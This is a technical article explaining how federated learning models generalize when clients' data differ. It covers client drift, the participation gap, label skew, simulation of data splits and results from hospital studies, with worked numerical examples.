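# Generalization in federated learning when clients' data differ

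## Federated learning, empirical risk and population risk

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. For example, a phone maker may want a model that predicts the next word a user will type, but the useful examples sit on millions of phones, and users have good reasons not to upload them. So each phone trains a copy of the model on its own text and sends back only the updated parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), which a central server combines into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method and its name while at Google, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They called the participants clients. Clients can also be institutions such as hospitals and banks. *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (Jimenez, Solans and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "cross-device"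 training, with very many small and unreliable clients, from "cross-silo" training, with a few institutions that each hold a lot of data.

Clients' data usually differ because people photograph different things and write in different styles, so one person's data don't represent everybody's. Standard learning theory assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (IID), so researchers call such data "non-IID" or heterogeneous. Heterogeneity can matter both during training and when the model is used on new data.

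### One round of FedAvg

The basic algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. It runs in rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends each of them the current model $w_t$.
2. Each selected client $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ examples. It takes a small batch $b$, computes the gradient of the loss (a number that measures how wrong the predictions are), moves the parameters a little way downhill, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, and repeats. The step size is $\eta$. With 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes over the data, that makes 240 local steps.
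3. Each client returns its model $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server takes a weighted average, $w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w_{t+1}^k$, where $n$ is the total number of examples on the selected clients.

Clients take many local steps to reduce communication, because phones have spare computing power but slow uploads. In McMahan and colleagues' 2016 experiments, this approach needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than communicating after every gradient step.

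If each client takes only one gradient step on all its data, the average of the clients' new models equals the model produced by one gradient step on the pooled data. With two or more steps this equality fails, and an average of neural networks is not guaranteed to perform well. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, and the result was bad. When the two networks started from the same parameters, their average did much better on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this shared starting point, since every client in a round starts from $w_t$.

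### Why local models drift apart

The second local step causes a problem because each client computes it at a different point. Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$ and two clients have equally many examples. Client 1's loss is $w^2/2$, which is lowest at 0. Client 2's loss is $9(w-1)^2/2$, which is lowest at 1 and has nine times the curvature. The average of the two losses is lowest at $w = 0.9$.

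Suppose both clients start at the best point, 0.9, with a step size of 0.1. After one step, client 1 is at 0.81 and client 2 at 0.99, so their average is still 0.9. After a second step they are at 0.729 and 0.999, and averaging them moves the model to 0.864, away from the best point, although every gradient was exact. If every round uses two local steps, the model settles near 0.839. If each client instead trains until it stops moving, the clients end at 0 and 1, the server's average is 0.5, and the joint loss is 0.625, compared with 0.225 at the best point.

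This effect is called client drift, and *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) explains it in general terms. Each local model moves toward its own client's optimum, so the server's model moves toward the average of those optima, which need not be the optimum of the average loss. The paper also proves that, even with exact gradients and every client participating, there are strongly convex losses on which FedAvg's error after $R$ rounds is at least of order $G^2/R^2$, where $G$ measures how much the clients' gradients differ. Smaller steps reduce the drift but slow the training. The paper's algorithm, also called SCAFFOLD, corrects each local step by subtracting an estimate of the client's own gradient and adding an estimate of the average gradient.

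Drift is not always harmful. Sun and Tao (2026), in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning*, give an example with two clients whose losses have equal curvature and optima at −1 and +1. Starting from 0, the local models move apart, but their average stays at 0, the correct answer, so the distance between local models is a poor measure of the harm drift causes. FedAvg can also converge when clients' data are heterogeneous, and *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (2026) calls the effect of heterogeneity on the algorithm "not fully settled".

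### The two risks and the gap between them

All of this concerns the loss on the training data, but a model's users care about its loss on new data, which needs a separate definition.

Let $x$ be an input, such as a photo, and $y$ its label, such as "cat". Client $k$ draws its examples from a probability distribution $P_k(x,y)$, and heterogeneity means that these distributions differ between clients. The loss $\ell(w; x, y)$ measures the error of the model $w$ on one example. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. It is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and 4.6 if it was 1%.

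Give each client a weight $\lambda_k \ge 0$, with the weights summing to one. The empirical risk is the weighted average loss on the examples the clients trained on:

$$\hat R(w) = \sum_k \lambda_k \, \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{j=1}^{n_k} \ell(w; x_{kj}, y_{kj}).$$

The same weights define a mixture distribution, $P_\lambda = \sum_k \lambda_k P_k$. To draw from it, pick client $k$ with probability $\lambda_k$ and then draw an example from that client. The population risk is the expected loss on a new example from the mixture:

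$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_\lambda}\, \ell(w; x, y) = \sum_k \lambda_k \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_k}\, \ell(w; x, y).$$

The generalization gap is the difference, $R(w) - \hat R(w)$.

The weights $\lambda_k$ affect which clients the model serves well. FedAvg usually sets $\lambda_k = n_k/n$, which counts every example equally, while $\lambda_k = 1/K$ counts each of the $K$ clients equally. Suppose one client has 900 examples and a loss of 0.1, and another has 100 examples and a loss of 1.1. The same model then has an average loss of 0.2 under the first weighting and 0.6 under the second. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, objected that federated learning had left its target distribution unspecified. Whether a phone takes part in training depends on conditions such as whether it is charging, so the mixture of clients in training may differ from the mixture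 in use. The model may also serve clients that never took part in training, which changes the population again.

If a model is fixed before any data are drawn, its expected empirical risk equals its population risk. Training creates a gap between the two because it picks $w$ for doing well on a particular sample, and some of that success is due to chance and won't carry over to new data. Much of the theory bounds the expected gap, averaged over random draws of the data and the randomness of training. *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2026) defines "generalization error" this way. In a single run, the gap can be larger or smaller than this average.

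By definition, population risk is empirical risk plus the gap. So a small gap can go with a bad model. Compare two classifiers on a task with two equally common classes:

- Always answers "50% each": empirical risk 0.69, gap 0, population risk 0.69.
- Fits the training data closely: empirical risk 0.05, gap 0.20, population risk 0.25.

The first classifier generalizes perfectly and has learned nothing. Anyone who deploys a model should prefer the second, despite its gap. Sun and Tao put the same point as an inequality. Let $\hat w$ be the trained model and $w^*$ the model with the lowest population risk. Then

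$$\mathbb{E}[R(\hat w) - R(w^*)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[R(\hat w) - \hat R(\hat w)] \;+\; \mathbb{E}[\hat R(\hat w) - \min_w \hat R(w)].$$

The left side is the excess risk, which measures how much worse the trained model is than the best possible model. The first term on the right is the expected gap, and the second is the training shortfall, the amount by which the trained model's empirical risk exceeds the lowest achievable value. The inequality holds because $w^*$ does not depend on the sample, so its expected empirical risk equals $R(w^*)$, and the minimum of $\hat R$ is at most $\hat R(w^*)$. Client drift directly affects the second term. In the example with optima at 0 and 1, stopping at 0.5 leaves a training shortfall of 0.4. A theorem that bounds only the first term does not account for this loss, and it is easy to mistake such a theorem for a stronger result.

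### Kinds of heterogeneity

"The clients' data differ" covers several situations. To separate them, factor each client's joint distribution in two ways:

$$P_k(x,y) = P_k(x)\,P_k(y \mid x) = P_k(y)\,P_k(x \mid y).$$

A client's joint distribution over inputs x and labels y can be written as P(x)P(y | x), where an input is drawn and then labeled, or as P(y)P(x | y), where a label is drawn and then an input with that label. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) classifies heterogeneity by which of these factors varies between clients, and most later lists follow it.

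| Kind | What differs between clients | What the clients share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label skew | class proportions $P_k(y)$ | $P(x \mid y)$ | Phones in Australia hold more photos of kangaroos |
| Covariate shift | inputs $P_k(x)$ | $P(y \mid x)$ | People write the same letters with a different slant and stroke width |
| Concept shift | labels for the same input, $P_k(y \mid x)$ | possibly $P(x)$ | One person marks a newsletter as spam; another wants to read it |
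| Quantity skew | number of examples $n_k$ | possibly the whole distribution | One phone holds ten thousand photos, another forty |

Real federations mix these, and the categories overlap even in theory. If clients differ in $P_k(y)$ but share $P(x \mid y)$, then by Bayes' rule $P_k(y \mid x)$ generally differs too. For example, a blurry brown animal is more likely to be a kangaroo in Queensland than in Norway. Label skew therefore usually comes with some concept shift. Many authors also use "label skew" loosely for any difference in class proportions, even when $P_k(x \mid y)$ differs too, as when parked cars are under snow in one region and not in another.

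Authors use the term "concept drift" in different senses. In the older sense, it is a change over time, as when the person who marked the newsletter as spam last year wants it now. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026) uses this sense, defining drift as change over time at one client and heterogeneity as variation across clients at one moment. But Pang, Ergetu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Aggregation Strategy Selection in Federated Learning*, use "concept drift" for clients whose $P_k(y \mid x)$ differ, which is concept shift in the table above. *FedDAA* (2025) defines the term to cover both, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* applies it to the snowy cars. It is safest to call disagreement between clients concept shift and change over time concept drift, and to check which one an author means.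 Client drift is unrelated to either, since it happens to models, not data.

### Measuring the differences

Theorems need a number for how far apart two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are, and three measures recur.

- The total variation distance, $\tfrac12 \sum_z |P(z) - Q(z)|$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event, and it runs from 0 to 1.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_z P(z) \log \frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$, is the average extra cross-entropy loss from predicting with $Q$ when the data come from $P$; it is not symmetric, and it is infinite if $Q$ rules out something that $P$ can produce.
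- The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn $P$ into $Q$, so it depends on how far apart the individual data points are.

If a client's photos are 90% cats and 10% dogs while the population is split evenly, the total variation distance is 0.4 and the KL divergence from client to population is 0.37. The Wasserstein distance also depends on the distance chosen between cats and dogs. If that distance is 1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.4.

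That coincidence explains a confusing use of the term "earth mover's distance" in the federated learning literature. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) uses it for the distance between class proportions, but computes $\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$, which ranges from 0 to 2 and is twice the total variation distance. Figures reported in different papers may therefore differ by a factor of two because of the definition used.

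### Simulating skew with a Dirichlet distribution

Few public datasets come already divided among real clients, so researchers split ordinary datasets among simulated ones. The standard method comes from *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019). It draws each client's class proportions $q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of proportions that sum to one, and then gives the client images in those proportions. Here $p$ holds the class proportions of the whole population. Hsu and colleagues divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each.

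The concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls the skew. Every client's class proportions approach $p$ as $\alpha$ grows, and each client's data concentrate in a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero. The share of class $i$ varies across clients with standard deviation $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/(\alpha+1)}$. With ten equally common classes, each share averages 10%, and its standard deviation is 3 percentage points at $\alpha = 100$, 9 at $\alpha = 10$ and 29 at $\alpha = 0.1$. Some papers instead set the parameter for each class to $\alpha$. For the same ten classes, their $\alpha = 0.1$ is the same as $\alpha = 1$ in the recipe above, so the same value of $\alpha$ can mean rather different amounts of skew in different papers.

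The recipe picks images at random within each class, so it produces label skew without changing $P(x \mid y)$. The balanced version has no quantity skew either. In *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021) examined what this kind of split misses, using handwritten characters that can be divided by label or by writer. In a two-dimensional plot of the raw images, each writer's characters clustered together, while a client's images from the label split looked much like the whole dataset.

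Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026) report in *Federated Dataset Simulation* that Dirichlet label splits are still the prevailing protocol. They point out that the method cannot be used for tasks such as image segmentation, where an example has no single label. Their alternative passes the images through a pretrained vision model, groups similar ones into clusters and makes each cluster a client. They compared the methods on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photos, with ten clients. The Fréchet inception distance between clients' image features was 7 for a random split, 39 for a Dirichlet split at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 146 for the clusters. The clusters also produced more label skew than the Dirichlet split (a divergence of 0.66 against 0.57), although the clustering method does not use labels. Siomos and colleagues add that even a large distance can have a negligible effect on training if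 clients differ only in something the model easily learns to ignore, such as added noise or rotation.

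## Which population: clients that took part and clients that did not

Suppose four hospitals train a model that predicts heart disease. Its population risk depends on whose future patients count, and there are at least three reasonable answers:

- new patients at the same four hospitals;
- patients at hospitals that took no part in the training;
- a mix that somebody states in advance, such as a country's patients, 40% of them in rural clinics.

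Papers use "the true distribution" for the mixture $P_\lambda$ of the four training hospitals, for the same mixture with target weights in place of $\lambda$, or for the distribution at other hospitals. When the weights change, Mohri and colleagues' agnostic method guards against the worst weights in a set, and a developer who knows only the target's class proportions can correct for those. Generalizing to other hospitals is harder. The training data contain nothing from them, so any claim about them needs an assumption about how they relate to the four.

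### Clients as a random sample

Yuan and colleagues assume that the clients themselves are a random sample. A meta-distribution $Q$, meaning a probability distribution over all possible clients, produces $K$ clients, and each client $k$ then draws its examples from its own distribution $P_k$. Write $R_c(w)$ for the expected loss of the model $w$ on a new example from client $c$, and $\hat R_k(w)$ for its average loss on client $k$'s training examples. If every client counts equally, the model has three risks:

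$$\hat R(w) = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K \hat R_k(w), \qquad R_{\text{part}}(w) = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K R_k(w), \qquad R_{\text{all}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim Q}\, R_c(w).$$

The empirical risk is $\hat R$, the risk on new data from the clients that took part is $R_{\text{part}}$, and the risk on a client picked at random from all the clients the model might serve is $R_{\text{all}}$. The out-of-sample gap is $R_{\text{part}} - \hat R$, and the participation gap is $R_{\text{all}} - R_{\text{part}}$. When the target is all clients, the two add up to the generalization gap.

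Wang, Long and Mao (2025) noted in *Generalization in Federated Learning* that most studies of generalization in the field cover only participating clients. A theorem that bounds "the generalization error of federated learning" therefore often applies only to new data from those clients, such as new patients at the hospitals that took part in training.

If all clients share one distribution, so that $P_c = P$ for every client $c$, the participation gap is zero. In that case $R_c(w)$ has the same value $r(w)$ for every client, so $R_{\text{part}}(w) = \frac1K \cdot K\, r(w) = r(w)$ and $R_{\text{all}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim Q}\, r(w) = r(w)$. This holds for every $w$, regardless of how the clients trained it or how many took part.

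The expected participation gap can be nonzero only if clients differ and training has fitted the particular clients in the sample. A model chosen before any clients joined has an expected participation gap of zero even if the clients differ widely, just as its expected out-of-sample gap is zero.

### A worked example

A small model shows how the two gaps behave. Each client has a mean $\mu_k = \theta + a_k$, where $\theta$ is the average over all clients and $a_k$ is the client's own deviation, with variance $s_1$. Its data points are $x_{kj} = \mu_k + e_{kj}$, where the noise $e_{kj}$ has variance $s_2$. There are $K$ clients with $n$ points each, the loss is $(w - x)^2$, and training returns the average of all $Kn$ points:

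$$W = \theta + \bar a + \bar e.$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average of the $K$ deviations, with variance $s_1/K$, and $\bar e$ is the average of all the noise terms, with variance $s_2/(Kn)$.

A new point from an unseen client is $x = \theta + a' + e'$. Since $x$ is independent of $W$, their variances add, and the expected loss is $s_1 + s_1/K + s_2 + s_2/(Kn)$.

For a new point from a client that took part, the error is $(\bar a - a_k) + (\bar e - e')$. Now $\bar a$ contains $a_k$ with weight $1/K$, so the two partly cancel. The variance of their difference is

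$$\left(1 - \tfrac1K\right)^2 s_1 + \frac{K-1}{K^2}\, s_1 = s_1\left(1 - \tfrac1K\right).$$

For a training point, the same cancellation also happens in the noise, because $\bar e$ contains $e_{kj}$ with weight $1/(Kn)$. The three risks are then:

| Tested on | Expected loss | With $K=10$, $n=100$, $s_1=s_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Training points | $s_1(1-\frac1K) + s_2(1-\frac1{Kn})$ | 1.899 |
| New points, same clients | $s_1(1-\frac1K) + s_2(1+\frac1{Kn})$ | 1.901 |
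| New points, unseen clients | $s_1(1+\frac1K) + s_2(1+\frac1{Kn})$ | 2.101 |

Subtracting the rows gives an out-of-sample gap of $2s_2/(Kn) = 0.002$ and a participation gap of $2s_1/K = 0.2$. The derivation uses only independence and variances, so the data need not be Gaussian.

The participation gap doesn't depend on $n$. If each client collects 10,000 points instead of 100, the out-of-sample gap falls to 0.00002, but the participation gap stays at 0.2. Only more clients can shrink it. With 1,000 points in total, the total gap is 0.202 for 10 clients with 100 points each, 0.022 for 100 clients with 10 points each, and 0.004 for 1,000 clients with one point each.

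In the example, $W$ has variance 0.101 around $\theta$, while a single point from a random client has variance 2, so the 1,000 points give about as precise an estimate of $\theta$ as 20 independent points would. Survey statisticians have long known this, and Filatrella and colleagues trace the idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 notion of an effective sample size.

Even the perfect global model, $w = \theta$, has a loss of 2, which makes up most of the loss in the table and isn't part of any gap. Half of that 2 arises because clients have different means and one number can't fit them all. A client that used the average of its own 100 points would have an expected loss of only 1.01. An unseen client with no data can't compute such an average, so good results for personalized models on participating clients are weak evidence of how well new clients will do.

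### Clients that come in clusters

Clients often belong to groups. Hospitals in one region treat patients with similar living conditions and follow the same referral rules, and a federation with many hospitals may cover only a few regions. Filatrella and colleagues describe such a population as a tree in which the meta-distribution produces clusters, each cluster produces clients, and each client produces data points, with further levels if needed. Each node is a distribution from which its children are drawn, and every node on a level has the same number of children.

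The gap is then the sum of one term per level. For each node, we take the difference between the model's expected loss on fresh data from that node and the average of its expected losses on fresh data from the node's children. Averaging these differences over the nodes at a level gives that level's term. With one level of clients and one of data points, the two terms are the participation gap and the out-of-sample gap.

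They also work out the averaging model for such a tree. Let level $l$ have variance $\sigma_l^2$ and $N_l$ nodes in total, and set $V = \sum_l \sigma_l^2$ and $\Delta = \sum_l \sigma_l^2/N_l$. The error has variance $V + \Delta$ on a new point and $V - \Delta$ on a training point, so the gap for the squared loss is $2\Delta$. In the example above, this is $2(0.1 + 0.001) = 0.202$, as before. They use the absolute error instead, which gives a gap of 0.057 in the same example, and compare this gap with a bound based on the Wasserstein distance.

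When clients are clustered, a federation can narrow the gap more by covering more clusters than by adding clients to the same ones. With 5 regions, 4 hospitals per region, 100 patients per hospital and a variance of 1 at every level, the gap is $2(\frac15 + \frac1{20} + \frac1{2000}) = 0.501$, and the regions contribute 0.4 of that. Having ten times as many hospitals in the same 5 regions would lower the gap only to 0.410, while spreading the original 20 hospitals over 20 regions would lower it to 0.201. A test on new hospitals in the old regions would miss the regional part entirely, so results on "unseen clients" need to specify whether the clients come from new regions.

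### Measuring both gaps

The variances are unknown in real data, so Yuan and colleagues estimate the gaps with a three-way split. They hold out some clients entirely, typically 20%, and then typically 20% of the examples within each remaining client. The model trains on the rest, and its results on the training examples, the held-out examples and the held-out clients estimate $\hat R$, $R_{\text{part}}$ and $R_{\text{all}}$ respectively. Earlier work usually made only one of the two splits. Holding out only clients can't separate the two gaps, and holding out only examples gives no information about unseen clients.

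They ran this on six tasks. The two EMNIST tasks use handwritten characters, and each client is a writer. In Shakespeare, each client is a character in one of the plays, and the model predicts the next letter. In Stack Overflow, each client is a user of the site, and the model predicts the next word. The photos in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are not grouped by owner, so they divided them among simulated clients using the "semantic" method described below. The training algorithms were variants of FedAvg. The table gives accuracy in percent and the gaps in percentage points.

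| Task | Training examples | New examples, same clients | Unseen clients | Out-of-sample gap | Participation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, digits only | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 91.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 14.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 42.6 | 3.0 |
| Shakespeare | 58.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
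| Stack Overflow | 26.4 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

All six tasks have a participation gap, but on five it is smaller than the out-of-sample gap, and on the two text tasks it is tiny. Training centrally on the pooled data for the same tasks also gave participation gaps of 0.4 to 4.3 points. So the gap comes from which clients supplied data, not from averaging local models. The learning rates were chosen using the sum of the two held-out accuracies, so neither held-out set was a completely untouched test.

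The averages also hide how the gap varies across clients. On the EMNIST digits, the median writer has 100% accuracy in both the participating and the unseen group. At the fifth percentile, participating writers have 100% accuracy, but unseen writers have 91.7%. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the drop from participating to unseen clients is 4.4 points at the 75th percentile and 0.5 points at the fifth.

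Two further experiments are consistent with the averaging example. In the first, accuracy on unseen clients rose steadily and the participation gap tended to shrink as more clients took part. The second kept the total amount of EMNIST digit data fixed and varied the number of clients it was spread across, from 5% of the clients with 128 examples each to 80% with 8 each. Spreading the data across more clients gave better accuracy both on unseen clients and on new data from participating ones.

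### Splitting by label and splitting by writer

They also divided the EMNIST digits in two ways, by writer and with the Dirichlet label split of Hsu and colleagues. The split by writer produced a clear participation gap. The label split produced almost none, even though its clients had much more uneven class proportions. A researcher who measured heterogeneity by class proportions alone would have expected the label split to produce the larger gap.

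A short calculation explains most of this. Under pure label skew, all clients share $P(x \mid y)$, so the model's expected loss on class $y$ is one number, $r_y(w)$, whoever holds the image. A client with class proportions $q_c(y)$ has risk $\sum_y q_c(y)\, r_y(w)$. If $p(y)$ is the population's class proportion and $\bar q(y)$ the average over participating clients, then

$$R_{\text{all}}(w) - R_{\text{part}}(w) = \sum_y \big(p(y) - \bar q(y)\big)\, r_y(w).$$

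Seen and unseen clients differ only in a handful of class proportions, and those average out quickly. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, averaging over 272 clients, as in the main EMNIST experiment, reduces the standard deviation of a class share from 29 percentage points to 1.8. The total variation distance between $\bar q$ and $p$ is then typically about 0.07. If the error rates of the ten digits lie within 2 percentage points of each other, the participation gap can't be much more than 0.15 points. More extreme skew hardly changes this, because even when each client has a single class, the standard deviation of a class share before averaging is only 30 points.

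The argument is much weaker with few clients. With ten clients, each class share has a standard deviation of 9 points, and some classes may be nearly missing from training, which makes their $r_y$ large. So the EMNIST result is about federations with many clients and doesn't show that label skew is harmless to a group of six hospitals.

When the clients are writers, $P(x \mid y)$ itself differs. The loss on a seven depends on who wrote it, so there is no common $r_y$, and handwriting varies in many more ways than ten proportions can. Yuan and colleagues explain the difference through entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. A label-split client draws its sevens from everyone's sevens, so its data are varied and a few such clients cover the population. A real writer's sevens look alike. Using a small generative model, Yuan and colleagues estimated the entropy of clients' data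 at about 48 nats for label-split clients and 44 for real writers. (A nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms.) An appendix of the same paper gives 50 and 40, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but label-split clients have the higher entropy in both cases.

Their remedy for datasets without natural owners is semantic partitioning, which builds clients whose images resemble each other:

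1. Run every image through a pretrained vision network and compress the resulting features to 256 numbers.
2. Within each class, fit a mixture of Gaussians with as many clusters as there will be clients. This gives each client one style of apple, one style of bicycle and so on.
3. Join the clusters across classes. Pick two classes at random, compute the KL divergence between every pair of clusters, find the matching with the lowest total, and go on to the next class until each client has a cluster from every class.

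Clustering all images at once would be simpler, but the clusters would largely follow the labels and bring back the label skew, as happened in the simulation by Siomos and colleagues.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, label splits gave a minimal participation gap and semantic splits gave a visible one. On MNIST digits, semantic splitting produced clients with a consistent handwriting style, which is decent evidence that it imitates writers. The evidence is weaker for photos, because CIFAR has no real owners to compare with and the size of the gap depends on choices such as the number of clusters. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so with 100 clients an average cluster contains five images. The CIFAR rows in the table above show that a participation gap can arise, but their exact values mean little.

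### Clients that cannot take part

The two-level model assumes that participating and absent clients come from the same meta-distribution, but in practice clients are absent for particular reasons. In *Advocating for the Silent*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2023) list unstable networks and limited computing power, and point out that small connected devices often rely on a shared model they cannot help train. They define the target as all possible clients, whether or not they could ever train.

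If clients' reasons for not taking part are related to their data, adding participants won't close the gap. In the averaging example, let the absent clients' means be centred on $\theta + d$ instead of $\theta$. Their expected loss rises by $d^2$, and the participation gap becomes $2s_1/K + d^2$. Only the first term vanishes as $K$ grows. People with old phones and poor connections may well write differently from other users, in which case a random split of the phones that did take part will underestimate the gap. To address this, Wu and colleagues give more weight to clients with more varied labels and select clients whose gradients are least like the others'. They report better accuracy than the methods they compared against, but they tested on benchmark datasets, not on devices that had really stayed out.

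### Measurements since 2025

*pMixFed* (2025) reports that two existing personalization methods, FedAlt and FedSim, do poorly on clients that never took part in training, and that its own method improves markedly as more clients participate.

Hospitals are the most useful test because the differences in their data are real, but testing on outside hospitals is still uncommon. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies included such tests, and that results on outside data were typically lower.

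A model trained on one client's data can do worse on a client that did not take part. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* compared models from two hospital centres, in Gainesville and Jacksonville, using AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. For prolonged stays in intensive care, Gainesville's model scored 0.82 on Jacksonville's patients, compared with 0.89 for Jacksonville's own model. Jacksonville's model scored 0.79 on Gainesville's patients, compared with 0.90 for Gainesville's own. A federated model trained with SCAFFOLD at both centres scored 0.90 in Gainesville and 0.87 in Jacksonville. For wound complications, however, Gainesville's model did at least as well in Jacksonville as the local one.

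*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) compares models trained with every site to models trained with one site left out, scoring both on the excluded site's patients. It uses three medical datasets that come already divided among four to six sites. Leaving a site out lowered accuracy by up to 34.4 points for heart disease and 42.0 points for skin lesions, and lowered the C-index by up to 14.9 points for breast cancer. The C-index is the share of patient pairs that a model puts in the right order of survival. These are the largest losses across sites and many rules for combining the models, so typical losses are smaller. The test sets are also small. The European breast cancer site had 33 test patients, two of whom died. Another site's score went up under most rules when it was left out.

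Malkani compares two models on one hospital's patients, while the participation gap compares one model on two groups of clients. His comparison is closer to what a hospital wants to know before joining a federation. In the averaging example, joining lowers a client's expected loss by about $s_1(\frac1K + \frac1{K-1})$. With four hospitals, that is 0.58 of the variance between hospitals, compared with 0.5 for the participation gap. With a thousand clients, both are about 0.002. But joining doesn't guarantee a benefit. One skin-lesion centre held 53.4% of the training images, and under some weighted rules it alone determined the shared model. The other five centres then lost at most 0.7 points by leaving.

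In *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM*, centrally trained models that forecast patients' measurements also had errors 7.9% to 12.8% higher on hospitals left out of training than on the standard test. The most accurate model on the standard test, a neural network, had the largest increase but was still the most accurate on the new hospitals.

Simulated clinics are less informative than real ones. Süwer, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net*, predicted hospital readmissions at 26 unseen clinics. The federated model's AUROC was 0.603 with 10 training sites and 0.597 with 50, where 0.5 is guessing. The clinics were equal slices of one dataset, so they probably differed much less than real clinics do.

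*Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* (Trottet, Doenz and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on real sites. It used about 130,000 children's visits to 92 health facilities in Tanzania and Rwanda, with 18 facilities kept out of training. On those 18, the modular federated model had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.80, where a perfect model scores 1, and a standard federated network had 0.77. Both beat a model trained on the pooled data, although that model had matched the modular one on new patients at the participating facilities. Trottet and colleagues suspect that federated averaging acts as a regularizer and keeps the model from overfitting to the facilities with the most data.

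The choice of weights may also explain part of the result. The scores and federated training weight facilities equally, while pooled training weights each facility by its number of visits. The pooled model was therefore trained for a somewhat different population from the one it was tested on.

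## Label skew: clients with different class proportions

Two clinics differ by label skew alone if patients with the same disease look alike at both, but one clinic sees a higher proportion of malaria patients. Under label skew, all clients share the distribution of inputs within each class, $P_k(x \mid y) = P(x \mid y)$, while the class proportions $P_k(y)$ differ. The mixture of the clients then has the same $P(x \mid y)$, with class proportions $P(y) = \sum_k \lambda_k P_k(y)$.

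### The logit shift

Bayes' rule gives the best possible predictor for client $k$ and for the pooled data:

$$P_k(y \mid x) = \frac{P_k(y)\,P(x \mid y)}{P_k(x)}, \qquad P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y)\,P(x \mid y)}{P(x)}.$$

Dividing one by the other removes $P(x \mid y)$:

$$P_k(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)\cdot\frac{P_k(y)}{P(y)}\cdot\frac{P(x)}{P_k(x)}.$$

The last factor is the same for every class, so it only makes the probabilities sum to one. The client's best predictor therefore multiplies the pooled predictor's probability for each class by $P_k(y)/P(y)$ and rescales the results.

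A neural classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Multiplying a probability by a factor is the same as adding the factor's logarithm to the logit:

$$f^{(k)}_y(x) = f_y(x) + \log\frac{P_k(y)}{P(y)}.$$

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Aggregation*, also apply Bayes' rule to a softmax classifier and find a log ratio of class proportions in the intercepts of its last layer. This shift does not depend on $x$, so under pure label skew, clients could share the whole network except for one intercept per class.

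Some authors define label skew in a way that rules this shift out. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022), which introduced FedLC, and *FedCC* (Ye, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) both assume that clients share $P(y \mid x)$ and differ in $P(y)$. Under that assumption every client has the same best predictor, so nothing needs correcting. But FedLC's derivation relies on a shared $P(x \mid y)$, so the exact definition fits it better. Listo Zec, Breitholtz and Johansson (2025) point out in *Overcoming label shift with target-aware federated learning* that both assumptions can hold if the input determines the label. A sharp photo of a panda nearly determines its label, so the shift matters mostly for ambiguous inputs.

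### A good global model that loses to guessing

Suppose there is one binary feature $x$, with $P(x=1 \mid y=1) = 0.8$ and $P(x=1 \mid y=0) = 0.2$. Client A's data are 90% class 1 and client B's are 10% class 1. The two clients are weighted equally, so the pooled data are half class 1.

| | Client A | Client B | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of class 1 when $x=1$ | 97% | 31% | 80% |
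| Probability of class 1 when $x=0$ | 69% | 3% | 20% |
| Best prediction | always 1 | always 0 | $y = x$ |
| Error of that prediction on the same data | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The best single model for the pooled population predicts $y = x$. It errs 20% of the time on each class, and therefore at both clients. Always guessing a client's majority class ignores the input but errs only 10% of the time there.

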